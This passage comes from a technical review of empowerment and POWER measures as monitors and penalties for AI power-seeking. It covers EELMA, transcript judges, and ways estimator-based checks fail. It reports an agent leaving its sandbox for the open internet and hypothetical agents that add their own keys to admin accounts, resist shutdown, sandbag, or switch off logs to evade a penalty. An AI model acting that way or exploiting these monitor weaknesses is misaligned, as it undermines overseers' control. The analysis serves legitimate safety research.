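The first three measure the influence of a single action under the recorded policy, which is a form of effective empowerment. Their maps are poor partly because they measure a different quantity. The InfoNCE version also compared each action with only seven others, so its estimate could never exceed 3 bits.

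A second test used the estimates to guide exploration. The tasks gave the agent no reward until it reached a goal, and Garg and colleagues added a bonus that encouraged it to pass through states with high estimated empowerment. The agent with the bonus did better than the standard agent in five of nine combinations of task and data set, and about the same in the other four. The researchers tried three sizes of bonus for each combination and reported the best, so these results also contain some selection error. On one maze, however, every size helped.

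Good maps and better exploration are evidence that the method ranks states sensibly, but only weak evidence that its values in bits are accurate. Nobody compared its estimates with exact values in a small world, as Mohamed and Rezende did with their method. Garg and colleagues added noise to the actions so that the estimate would depend on how far apart the skills' futures are, yet the average estimate hardly changed when they varied the noise a thousandfold. The smoothing built into the networks probably matters more than the noise, in which case the value in bits would depend partly on the network's design.

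Ji and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the offline method, wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that scalably maximized potential empowerment in high-dimensional, continuous settings. In their view, skill-learning methods such as that of Gregor and colleagues maximize effective empowerment from a given starting state. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment also has to compare starting states and move to the best one. The offline estimator can score states for that comparison, but the exploration tests used the score only as a temporary bonus that faded out halfway through training.

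### Abilities that never appear in the record

Estimated empowerment can be wrong when the record contains too little variety. In one of the robot football data sets, the robot nearly always dribbled when it was near the ball. With a weak penalty for departing from recorded actions, the estimate correctly peaked at the ball, where the robot had the most control. With a penalty ten times stronger, the estimate was low there, because all 50 learned skills dribbled and so led to the same futures.

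Garg and colleagues could recognize the hole as a mistake because they knew that a robot next to a ball has many options. They report that the estimates are good only when the penalty is within a range of about a factor of ten. A developer checking whether a software agent has an unexpected ability doesn't know what the map should look like, so they cannot choose the penalty by looking for such mistakes.

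No setting is right for actions that never occur. Suppose an agent could have run a command in each of 10,000 independent decisions and never did. A developer can be 99% confident that the agent runs it less than 0.05% of the time under the same conditions. But the record would be identical whether the command deletes every backup or does nothing. Any method that uses only the record must therefore give the same estimate in both cases, even though the agent has one bit more control over the backups if the command deletes them.

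If a command never appears in the record, the agent may have had no reason to run it, or may have chosen not to. New instructions, further training or an unusual situation could change either. The record supports a lower limit on what the agent can do, since the agent can presumably repeat what it has done, but almost no upper limit beyond those set by the number of available actions and outcomes.

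Researchers also differ on whose abilities should count. Belikov describes empowerment as a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy. By that definition, anyone who can type into a terminal has as much empowerment as the best programmer in the world. Gregor and colleagues count only what the agent knows how to do, and add that an agent should look for states where it will have the most control after learning. Their version is more informative about a particular system, but a developer has to measure it again whenever the system improves.

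A developer can fill gaps in the record by resetting the environment and trying every action many times. The sample then covers the rare actions, and no common cause of the action and the outcome can explain the results. *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (2024) shows that, apart from a technical adjustment for very improbable outcomes, the error in the capacity is at most the largest error in any single action's divergence from a common reference distribution. Trying each of 256 commands 100 times takes 25,600 runs. There are again too many possible ten-step plans to try them all, so the developer has to search among them.

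Searching for one specific ability is easier than searching for all of them. A developer can run the agent in an isolated copy of the system and instruct or train it to switch a safeguard off in some runs and leave it on in others. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time in both cases, it has at least 0.71 bits of control over the safeguard, ignoring sampling error. This holds even if the agent never touched the safeguard in normal use.

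A failed attempt proves much less, since a random search can miss the one plan that works, and an agent that deliberately performs badly could fail every time. Training the agent to succeed is a stronger test than asking it to, but training can also miss a plan the agent never tries. A firm upper limit on what the agent could do has to come from the environment. If the agent's account lacks permission to change a safeguard, and the agent has no other way to reach it, then the agent has no control over that safeguard.

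## Measuring language model agents and detecting power-seeking

A language model agent observes web pages, files and error messages, and it acts by writing text. A developer can't list its states or look up the probability of each outcome, so neither counting nor exact calculation will work. Song and colleagues presented EELMA, which they describe as the first empowerment estimator for such agents, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They propose it mainly as a measure of general competence that doesn't need tasks with known answers. They also suggest using it to notice when an agent gains access to something, but their evidence for that use comes from one experiment.

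### How EELMA works

EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which measures how much an agent's current action reveals about what it will observe at a random later time, given what it observes now. The method has three steps.

1. A pretrained language model turns every observation and action into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a small network compresses to 32 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, so "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" no longer count as two different states.
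2. Two critics learn to recognize the later observation. One, g, sees only the present observation o. The other, f, sees the present observation and the action a. Both train with InfoNCE, picking the real later observation o_* out of a batch of 256 in which the wrong answers come from other runs.
3. The estimate is the average difference between the two critics' scores for the real later observation:

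$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(o,a,o_*)-g(o,o_*)\big]$$

If both critics learn the correct density ratios, the subtraction leaves log[P(o_*|o,a) / P(o_*|o)], whose average is the conditional mutual information.

InfoNCE gives a lower bound for each critic, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound. In the earlier web agent example, the page determines 6 bits and the action adds 0.5, so the two lower bounds can be at most 6.5 and 6 bits. Valid bounds of 6.2 and 5.9 would give an influence of 0.3 bits, which is too low, while 6.4 and 5.2 would give 1.2 bits, which is too high. Bounds of 5.7 and 5.9, also valid, would give −0.2 bits.

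EELMA subtracts the critics' raw scores, which adds a second source of error. An InfoNCE critic's scores are correct only up to a shift, which here depends on what the critic has seen:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}}\approx\mathfrak{E}+\mathbb{E}\big[C_1(o,a)-C_2(o)\big]$$

Suppose an action has no effect, but f gives every later page a score 0.3 bits higher than g does. Both critics are as accurate as possible, yet the estimate is 0.3 bits instead of zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge these residual terms, but write that they vanish at the optimum when the number of wrong answers is unlimited. That can't be right in general, because the shift cancels out of the InfoNCE loss however many answers there are. A developer could remove the shifts by normalizing each critic's scores over the batch, or fix their values with the "none of these" option that Ryu and colleagues added to InfoNCE.

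### Two small games

The estimates can still be good if the shifts happen to stay small. Song and colleagues checked this in two text-based games. In the first, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing boxes. In the second, the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods, which allows 81 configurations.

EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the reference values. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.056 bits in the grid, where the reference values averaged 0.134 bits, and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where they averaged 0.295 bits, so the errors are not negligible. The reference values are themselves plug-in estimates from the recorded games, so they are probably somewhat too high where data are scarce.

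Moves that the rules allow scored clearly higher than moves that change nothing. Less competent agents also scored lower. When the researchers dropped the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agents earned less reward, and their average score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Another language model, asked to read the transitions and judge the empowerment directly, gave estimates 10 to 25 times too high.

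One test of whether wording matters used a small language model to rewrite each state in varied prose. Counting then failed because it treats every new sentence as a new state, while EELMA's root-mean-square errors were slightly lower than before, at 0.048 bits for the grid and 0.127 bits for the Tower of Hanoi. However, an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for the rewritten Tower of Hanoi, against a reference value of 0.295. That is an average error of 0.27 bits, which is hard to reconcile with 0.127, since a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the average error on the same data. The rewriting itself was probably part of the problem, as one rewritten state called the four disks "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". The evidence that EELMA is robust to paraphrase is therefore convincing for the grid but not for the Tower of Hanoi.

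The choice of networks also affected accuracy. On the rewritten grid, the typical error was about 0.11 bits when the pretrained language model stayed fixed and 0.06 bits when a small add-on adapted it. Training collapsed when the researchers adjusted the model's own weights. Among three pretrained models, the smallest gave the best estimates. A developer working with real web pages has no reference values to guide these choices.

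### Web browsing and customer service

WebArena is a benchmark of everyday tasks on copies of real websites. Song and colleagues ran four models on four of its sites. The table gives success rates and estimated empowerment for the three that they report in most detail.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.51 bits | 12%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.71 bits | 17%, 0.39 bits |
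| Shopping | 16%, 0.50 bits | 13%, 0.69 bits | 15%, 0.55 bits |
| Shopping administration | 9%, 0.36 bits | 15%, 0.46 bits | 17%, 0.36 bits |

GPT-4o has the highest empowerment on every site, although o3 succeeded more often on three of the four. On Reddit, o3 has the highest success rate and the lowest empowerment. Song and colleagues compare empowerment with discounted reward rather than success rate. Discounted reward gives less credit for successes that took more steps, and o3 was often slow. The rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the calculation probably counted repeated training runs of the estimator as separate data points. Otherwise, with four models and no ties, the correlations could only be multiples of 0.2.

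On the shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest that the tasks there depend on reasoning about prices, which more control over the site doesn't improve. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as how varied the visited pages were, still had lower correlations with reward, at most 0.16.

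The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but scored about as high as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for the open internet, mostly for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it found there raised its score. That increase is a flaw in a measure of competence but desirable in a safety monitor, whose score should rise when an agent leaves its sandbox. However, the model's average was no higher than that of better-behaved models, so an alarm based on averages would have missed this behavior.

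A second benchmark, τ-bench, tests customer service agents that use software tools. For airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. For retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented tool calls, and different invalid calls returned different error messages. The estimate may well have been accurate, because the agents did determine which error message appeared, but the measured outcome included things nobody cares about, like the wallpaper menu in the earlier example.

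Song and colleagues justify using empowerment as a measure of competence with a theorem that effective empowerment is a lower bound on average reward. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, so reaching a particular error message is as likely to be the goal as completing a refund. The retail result shows what can happen when this assumption is far from true.

### The login test

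The experiment on gaining access used the shopping administration site without its automatic login. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed to log in on 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory it failed on all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182. The system prompt printed for WebArena gives the address of the page with the passwords. If the login test used the same prompt, the agents were following directions rather than breaking in.

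The averages of 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 for invalid ones treat each run as one observation. Averaging over individual entries instead gives the following figures, with the number of entries in brackets:

| Entry | Valid (bits) | Invalid (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 (458) | 0.170 (22) |
| Password | 0.210 (244) | −0.152 (265) |
| Both | 0.365 (702) | −0.127 (287) |

Most of the valid entries are usernames and nearly all of the invalid ones are passwords, so the bottom row partly compares usernames with passwords. If the invalid entries had the same mix as the valid ones, their average would be 0.06 bits and the gap would shrink from 0.49 to 0.31. The gap is statistically significant for passwords alone but not for usernames alone, since only 22 usernames are invalid. Even so, a valid password, which is what opens the site, scored less than half as much as a valid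 username and about the same as an invalid username.

The negative values must be errors, because an action's exact score is the KL divergence of the futures that follow the action from the futures that usually follow that page, and a KL divergence cannot be negative. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to finite samples and approximation, and describe the estimate as a lower bound that happens to lie below zero. But a difference between two critics' scores is not a lower bound, so the same kinds of error could also make other scores too high. For the invalid entries, the estimates are at least 0.127 bits too low on average, about a quarter of the gap in the bottom row. The errors may not cancel when we compare two actions on the same page, because the shift C₁ depends on the action.

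Even an exact score would have a more basic problem as an alarm. It measures how much an action changes the agent's future, whether the agent gains access or loses it. Of the 509 passwords, 48% were valid. Suppose the agent typed all of them on identical pages, a valid password always let it in, and an invalid one always left it outside. The exact scores would then be

$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.48}=1.06\ \text{bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\frac{1}{0.52}=0.94\ \text{bits}$$

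so they would barely distinguish success from failure. In the real runs an agent could retry after a failure, which lowers both scores but the invalid one more. The observed gap may reflect such retries, differences between the pages, or errors in the estimator. It may also reflect a common cause, since an agent that has already read the password page is more likely both to type a valid username and to get in. A better test for gained access would estimate the empowerment of the state before and after the login and compare the two.

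An action's exact score is at most log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that the agent takes it in that situation. An action that the agent takes 1% of the time can score up to 6.64 bits, one that it takes 75% of the time at most 0.42, and one that it always takes scores zero. An alarm based on this score could therefore catch a first, uncharacteristic seizure of access, but would respond less and less as the behaviour became habitual. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes empowerment as a way to characterize agency in AI systems, favours potential empowerment for a similar reason, namely that an agent's preferences narrow the range of actions it takes.

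### From a score to an alarm

The login test compares averages, but an alarm has to classify each action separately, and it can be useless even when the averages differ greatly. Suppose the scores for valid and invalid entries follow bell curves around the averages in the bottom row of the table, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits (an invented figure). With this many entries, the difference between the averages would be highly statistically significant, but a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the valid entries would also flag 62% of the invalid ones.

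Invalid passwords are also the wrong comparison, because a deployed alarm would mostly have to ignore ordinary clicks and searches, many of which lead to new pages. All of GPT-4o's actions on the standard shopping administration site scored an average of 0.46 bits, higher than the 0.37 for valid login entries. The two figures come from different versions of the site and may not be strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that logins would stand out from ordinary actions.

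Harmful actions are presumably rare, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Imagine an alarm that detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, in a system where one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. If an agent takes 20 actions in a run and false alarms occur independently, 64% of completely harmless runs will trigger at least one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm is that reliable, we would need to test it on more than 3,300 harmless actions with no false alarms. The 287 invalid entries could at best have shown a rate below about 1%.

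An alarm with many false positives can still be useful if checking its alerts takes little effort. Song and colleagues describe their method as preliminary screening, and a second, more resource-intensive check could examine the 5% of actions it flags. The base rate among those actions would be 1.8% instead of 0.1%.

The threshold must also be fixed before counting errors, because a threshold chosen on the test data will look more accurate than it is. This is difficult with EELMA. When Song and colleagues trained the estimator three times on GPT-4o-mini's shopping runs, the average estimates were 0.54, 0.48 and 0.46 bits, so whether the average exceeded a limit of 0.5 bits would have depended on the random seed. Scores for single actions probably vary more.

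A detector calibrated in one setting can lose accuracy in another. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probes while the model judged whether actions were safe, then applied them while it chose actions itself. The probes still ranked unsafe actions above safe ones better than chance, but the best threshold for separating them had moved, and recalibrating it recovered much of the lost accuracy. Recalibration requires labelled examples from the new setting, and for serious power-seeking there may be none.

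Rarity also affects the estimator's training. GPT-4o produced 702 valid login entries, so the critics had plenty of examples to learn from. If an agent disables a safeguard only once in 10,000 runs, learning what happens next barely improves the critics' training objective. Abilities that the agent never uses don't appear in the training data.

### Judging the transcript instead

Most recent work on detecting power-seeking uses a language model to judge a record of the agent's actions, rather than using information theory. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux system and gave them routine tasks in which extra access would help but was not necessary. A language model judge then looked for actions that went beyond what the task required. For example, an agent would be seeking power if it configured remote login as instructed but also added its own key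 to the administrator account.

The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. So 78% of the flags were correct, and the judge wrongly flagged about 0.4% of harmless tasks. This record is far better documented than EELMA's. But at the same false positive rate, at most 20% of flags would be correct if only one task in 1,000 involved power-seeking.

The number of missed cases is much less certain. The reviewers checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge considered harmless, found no mistakes, and assumed the rest were correct. If 1% of the 2,749 were in fact harmful, the judge would have missed 27 cases and its detection rate would be 60% instead of 100%. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and resist termination, but such blatant cases are the easiest to detect.

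Unlike an empowerment estimate, a judge can compare the access an agent took with what its task needed. It also makes different mistakes. Some of the behaviour flagged in Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be confusion, as when it finished a task and started the next one in the queue without being asked. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Azarm and colleagues had revised its instructions because it flagged too much.

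They also found that the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. If those were the true rates, 63% of the alarms on long tasks and 15% of those on short tasks would be correct, for the hypothetical alarm with 90% detection and 5% false alarms. Reviewers with limited time should therefore check alarms from long tasks first.

Classifying behaviour with a judge also requires a threshold. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a benchmark of 76 tasks in which a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above a fixed 0.5 counts as power-seeking. The paper also measures how often different judges agree. This is useful for checking stability, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) define an agent's power as the set of tools available to it, and remove the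 tools that a learned model predicts would lead to an unsafe state. This method doesn't require scoring behaviour.

These benchmarks could supply the labelled data that an empowerment alarm lacks. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for instance, tests whether agents working in a command line resist shutdown or acquire resources. It has 168 samples per model, and its recorded runs are public. A developer could choose an empowerment threshold using some of those tasks, count the alarm's errors on the others, and compare that count with a judge's.

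### POWER

When the work on EELMA first appeared, on a project page from the AI safety research programme MATS, MATS's *EELMA* (2025) described it as a way to quantify the POWER of language model agents. POWER, in capitals, is a different measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, where each goal is a reward function R that assigns a number to every state:

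$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

V*_R(s) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s if R were the reward function. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can move to any of n states in one step and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the best state, so its POWER is the expected maximum of n random numbers, n/(n + 1). POWER is 1/2 at a dead end and 2/3 with a choice between two states. The agents in the locked room can reach 8 and 64 states, so their POWER is 0.89 and 0.98, while their empowerment is 3 and 6 bits. POWER levels off with these rewards because the best of 8 is, on average, nearly as high as the best of 64.

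An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. This definition takes into account whether POWER rises or falls, so logging in and getting locked out would score differently, as they should. It also requires an explicit choice of goals, which heavily affects the result. For example, if the only goals considered reward being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER.

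Turner and colleagues prove when seeking POWER is optimal. If one path offers a copy of every option on another path, plus some others, then swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the path with fewer options into one that favours the path with more. So at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the path with more options or rank the two paths equally. Since a system that has been shut down has only one option, the theory implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals in many environments, if the agent maximises long-run average reward.

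The theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that researchers have struggled to use such theorems to establish the catastrophic behaviour that people cite them for. High POWER also does not always predict what an optimal agent will do. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the action leading to higher POWER, 3/4 instead of 2/3, is optimal for only a third of the reward functions.

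Empowerment is at best a rough substitute for a measure based on goals. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, its average Kendall rank correlation with a person's ability to attain goals was 0.58. The conditions were favourable because every possible outcome was one of the goals.

Estimating POWER in a small, fully known world means drawing many reward functions, solving for the best policy under each, and averaging the results. POWERplay, an open-source tool from Gladstone AI, does this for reinforcement learning agents, including some cases with several agents. Turner and colleagues offer a variant for settings where nobody can solve for the best policy, such as a website. It uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. They point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that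 you have the power to win.

Estimating this variant for a language model agent would mean giving it many different goals from the same starting state and recording how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent achieves 30% of 400 randomly chosen goals without logging in and 45% of another 400 after logging in. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points at 95% confidence. Comparing these two states takes 800 runs, and scoring every state in a single 20-step run with the same precision would take about 8,000. EELMA requires far less computation because it uses only the recorded runs, but the goal-based test measures something closer to what the alarm is meant to detect. The result still depends on who writes the goals and on whether the agent tries to achieve them. An agent that refuses some of the goals, or deliberately fails at them, will appear to have less power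 than it has.

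## Penalizing an agent's influence to avoid side effects

When an alarm misses a harmful action, the agent is no more likely to repeat it. When a penalty misses one, training can make that action more common. Let r be the task reward, 𝔈 the agent's true empowerment and $\hat{\mathfrak{E}}$ the estimate. An agent trained on the penalized reward maximizes

$$r-\lambda\hat{\mathfrak{E}}=r-\lambda\mathfrak{E}+\lambda\,(\mathfrak{E}-\hat{\mathfrak{E}})$$

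The first two terms on the right make up the objective the developer wants, which is the task reward minus a penalty of λ per bit of empowerment. The last term adds λ to the agent's reward for every bit by which the estimate is too low. A better estimator shrinks that term, but even a perfect one can't correct the penalty if empowerment itself is low for a harmful ability or high for a harmless one.

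### Buttons, bystanders and vases

Amodei and colleagues raised three objections to their own proposal, all of which would apply even if the estimate of empowerment were exact. The first is that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment rather than how much the agent changes it. With a penalty of half a point per bit, an agent would lose half a point for access to a button that cuts the power to a million homes, because the button gives it two options, or one bit. It would lose 5 points for access to a menu of 1,024 screen wallpapers.

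Recording the state of every home doesn't help, because the homes all lose power together and the outcome still has only two possible values. A developer could instead measure the information about each home separately and add up the results, which gives a million bits. But that sum depends on how the developer divides up the world, and counting each lamp separately would give an advertising sign with a million lamps on one switch the same score as the city.

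In the second case, a bystander writes down everything the agent does. Suppose a cleaning robot chooses among 16 movements at each of 250 steps. The notebook then contains 1,000 bits about the robot's choices, the most any outcome could contain, and the penalty is 500 points even if nobody reads the notes. The robot could avoid most of this penalty by working out of sight or switching off its activity log, so it would have a reason to escape observation. Leaving notes and logs out of the measured outcome removes that incentive, but the penalty then misses any real influence that passes through them, for example if the bystander is a supervisor who acts on the notes.

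The third case is a vase that the robot could break. While the vase is intact, the robot has 1 bit of control over it. With 100 steps to go and a penalty of half a point per bit at every step, the robot loses 50 points if it leaves the vase alone, and it can avoid nearly all of that penalty by smashing the vase immediately. To fix this, a developer could penalize only increases in empowerment over what the robot would have had by doing nothing. This removes the incentive to smash the vase but adds no penalty for smashing it.

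Penalizing decreases as well would deter simple breakage. However, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent can destroy some options while gaining others. Empowerment depends on how many options an agent has, not which ones, so an agent that can reach eight states before acting and eight different ones afterwards has an empowerment of 3 bits both times, and the penalty is zero.

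Later critics added two objections about arbitrary choices. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) objects that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that it changes abruptly with the horizon. For example, a two-action horizon includes fetching a key if the designer encodes that as one action, but not if it takes four. These problems seem easier to fix than the other three. Measuring the horizon in seconds makes the encoding matter less, and a random stopping time removes the sharp cut-off.

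### A penalty on a lower bound

Now suppose mutual information is the right measure and the developer estimates it with InfoNCE, using batches of 256, which limits the estimate to 8 bits. One policy picks among 512 equally likely actions, each with its own outcome, so its true influence is 9 bits. Another picks among 2^30 such actions, so its true influence is 30 bits, and it earns 3 more points on the task. Even with a perfect critic, the estimates average 7.5 bits for the first policy and 8.0 for the second.

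| Policy | Task reward | Reward after true penalty | Reward after estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits | 10 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 30 bits | 13 | −2.0 | 9.0 |

The estimated penalty reverses the ranking. Raising the penalty per bit would not fix this well because the estimates differ by less than half a bit. The developer would have to set it at nearly 7 points per bit for the 9-bit policy to score higher. That policy would then lose about 50 points for a task worth 10, so an agent that could do nothing without a penalty would do nothing.

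Other lower bounds have no fixed ceiling but pose a similar problem. An agent can lower the penalty by reducing its influence, or by making that influence harder for the critic to detect, for example by encrypting the files it writes.

### The CLUB upper bound

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, argue that lower bounds are unsuitable when the aim is to minimize mutual information, and propose an upper bound:

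$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[\log p(y\mid x)]$$

The first term is the average log-probability of an outcome given the action that led to it, and the second is the average given an unrelated action. Subtracting the average of log p(y) instead of the second term would give the true mutual information. Since p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over actions, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts too little unless actions and outcomes are independent, in which case it is exact.

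The bound can be very loose. For the device that copies a coin with a 10% error rate, it gives 1.27 bits, while the true value is 0.531 and a coin flip can't carry more than 1 bit. If the device never errs, the bound is infinite, because a mismatched pair has probability zero. For deterministic effects, the number of available actions therefore gives a better upper bound than CLUB.

CLUB also needs the probability of each outcome given each action, which a developer rarely knows. The variational version replaces it with a learned model q(y|x). If q(x,y) stands for p(x)q(y|x), the result is

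$$I_{\text{vCLUB}}=I+D\big(p(x)p(y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big)-D\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,q(x,y)\big)$$

This estimate is at least the true value if the model is closer to the real pairs than to the shuffled ones, which is Cheng and colleagues' condition. If the condition fails, the estimate is too low by less than the model's error, the last term in the formula. That limit is only reassuring if the error is small, and the developer can't measure the error without knowing the true dynamics. A model that ignores the action gives an estimate of zero, however much influence the agent has. A better model would not help with the earlier 40-bit lookup table, because random samples alone support no useful upper bound there.

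In tests on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, the learned version had the lowest average error of the estimators compared, including InfoNCE. However, when the true value is 10 nats, the exact CLUB bound for these variables is 34 nats, which is 24 too high, while InfoNCE can't be off by much more than 10. For the learned version to be more accurate than InfoNCE, errors in its model must have cancelled most of the bound's excess, and they may not cancel the same way for an agent.

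The earlier upper bound, from a predictor that doesn't see the action, avoids this problem because the predictor's errors only raise the bound. But penalizing that bound would punish the agent for all unpredictability, including what other people do, so the agent would gain by preventing people from doing anything surprising.

### Optimizing against an estimator

Training tends to exploit an estimator's errors even if the agent has no concept of an estimator. The selection effect that made the highest of many empowerment estimates too high also makes the lowest too low, and the behaviour with the lowest estimate receives the smallest penalty. Repeating the estimate would reveal a random error, but if the critic consistently underestimates that behaviour's empowerment, training will keep reinforcing it.

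Cheng and colleagues retrain their model as the system it measures changes. At each step, the model learns to predict outcomes from a new batch of data, and the system then changes to lower the estimate. If the system were an agent, the model would always be learning from behaviour that the agent is about to change. Retraining would correct errors on common behaviour, but it could miss a harmful action that the agent takes only once in a million steps.

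There is some evidence that an estimator's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to how it behaves in training. Another upper bound, from Poole and colleagues, was almost as accurate as CLUB in the Gaussian tests. But when Cheng and colleagues used that bound to limit how much information an image classifier kept about each image, the bound became numerically unstable and training failed. With the learned version of CLUB, the classifier misread 1.06–1.10% of handwritten digits, compared with 1.17–1.29% for three lower bounds. These error rates are only indirect evidence that mutual information fell. The classifier did slightly worse when CLUB used the exact probabilities, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that noise from the learned model helped the classifier generalize.

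Gritsai and colleagues had more success using their pretrained estimator, MIST, as a training objective. They used it to learn which 2 of 32 features affected an outcome, and it found them more reliably than KSG or MINE did. But they were maximizing information in a simple artificial problem, and they call the reliability of estimators during optimization "an open challenge".

The clearest evidence comes from learned reward models, which have a similar weakness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a language model to score well with a small reward model and judged the results with a larger one. The larger model's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 after this training. The two reward models' scores were correlated on the original model's answers, but the correlation broke down under optimization. Nobody appears to have tested influence penalties in the same way, by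 training an agent against an estimated penalty and then calculating its true influence in a world small enough to allow it.

### Experiments with the opposite sign

Most safety experiments with empowerment reward it. Zhao and colleagues gave a simulated agent a choice between a short path through a narrow tunnel and a longer path through open space. Empowerment was lower in the tunnel, where the agent's actions had less effect, and adding empowerment to the reward made the agent choose the longer path. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) describes the same kind of experiment. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes penalizing robots for entering states with low empowerment, first with a pendulum and then with an arm that must move objects around forbidden zones. It includes a plan and expected results but no findings.

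These projects use empowerment to measure the agent's own safety, since an agent with many options can usually recover from a mistake. Amodei and colleagues were instead worried about the safety of others. A robot trained to avoid low empowerment would fetch the key to the locked room and might well bring the bucket of water too. A developer could pursue both aims by applying them to different outcomes, such as rewarding a robot for control over its own joints and penalizing it for control over the rest of the room, but the penalty would still have all the problems above.

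### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a penalty that needs no estimate of influence. They take the model as it was before this training, call it the reference policy π₀, and subtract the KL divergence of the new policy from it:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \log_2\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

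The developer has both the new policy and the reference model, so both probabilities are known. If the new policy gives a word a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 1%, that word adds log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. This calculation doesn't rely on a critic that could be exploited, and its result has no upper limit.

But the penalty measures how unusual the agent's choices are, regardless of their consequences. If the reference policy presses the blackout button 0.1% of the time and the new policy presses it 10% of the time, the penalty is 0.53 bits. A harmless change of writing style that adds 0.1 bits to each of 100 sentences incurs a penalty of 10 bits. Small changes can also have a large combined effect. Over 1,000 steps, changes of 0.01 bits per step add up to 10 bits, which is enough to make an outcome nearly certain even if the reference policy reaches it only once in 1,000 runs. In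 a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference in any one situation and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They therefore penalize differences in state occupancy, the distribution over the states an agent visits. Their usual version also includes the actions taken there. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, which punishes visits to states that are rare under the reference more heavily than KL divergence does:

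$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Here μ_π and μ₀ are the occupancies of the new policy and the reference.

This comes with a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

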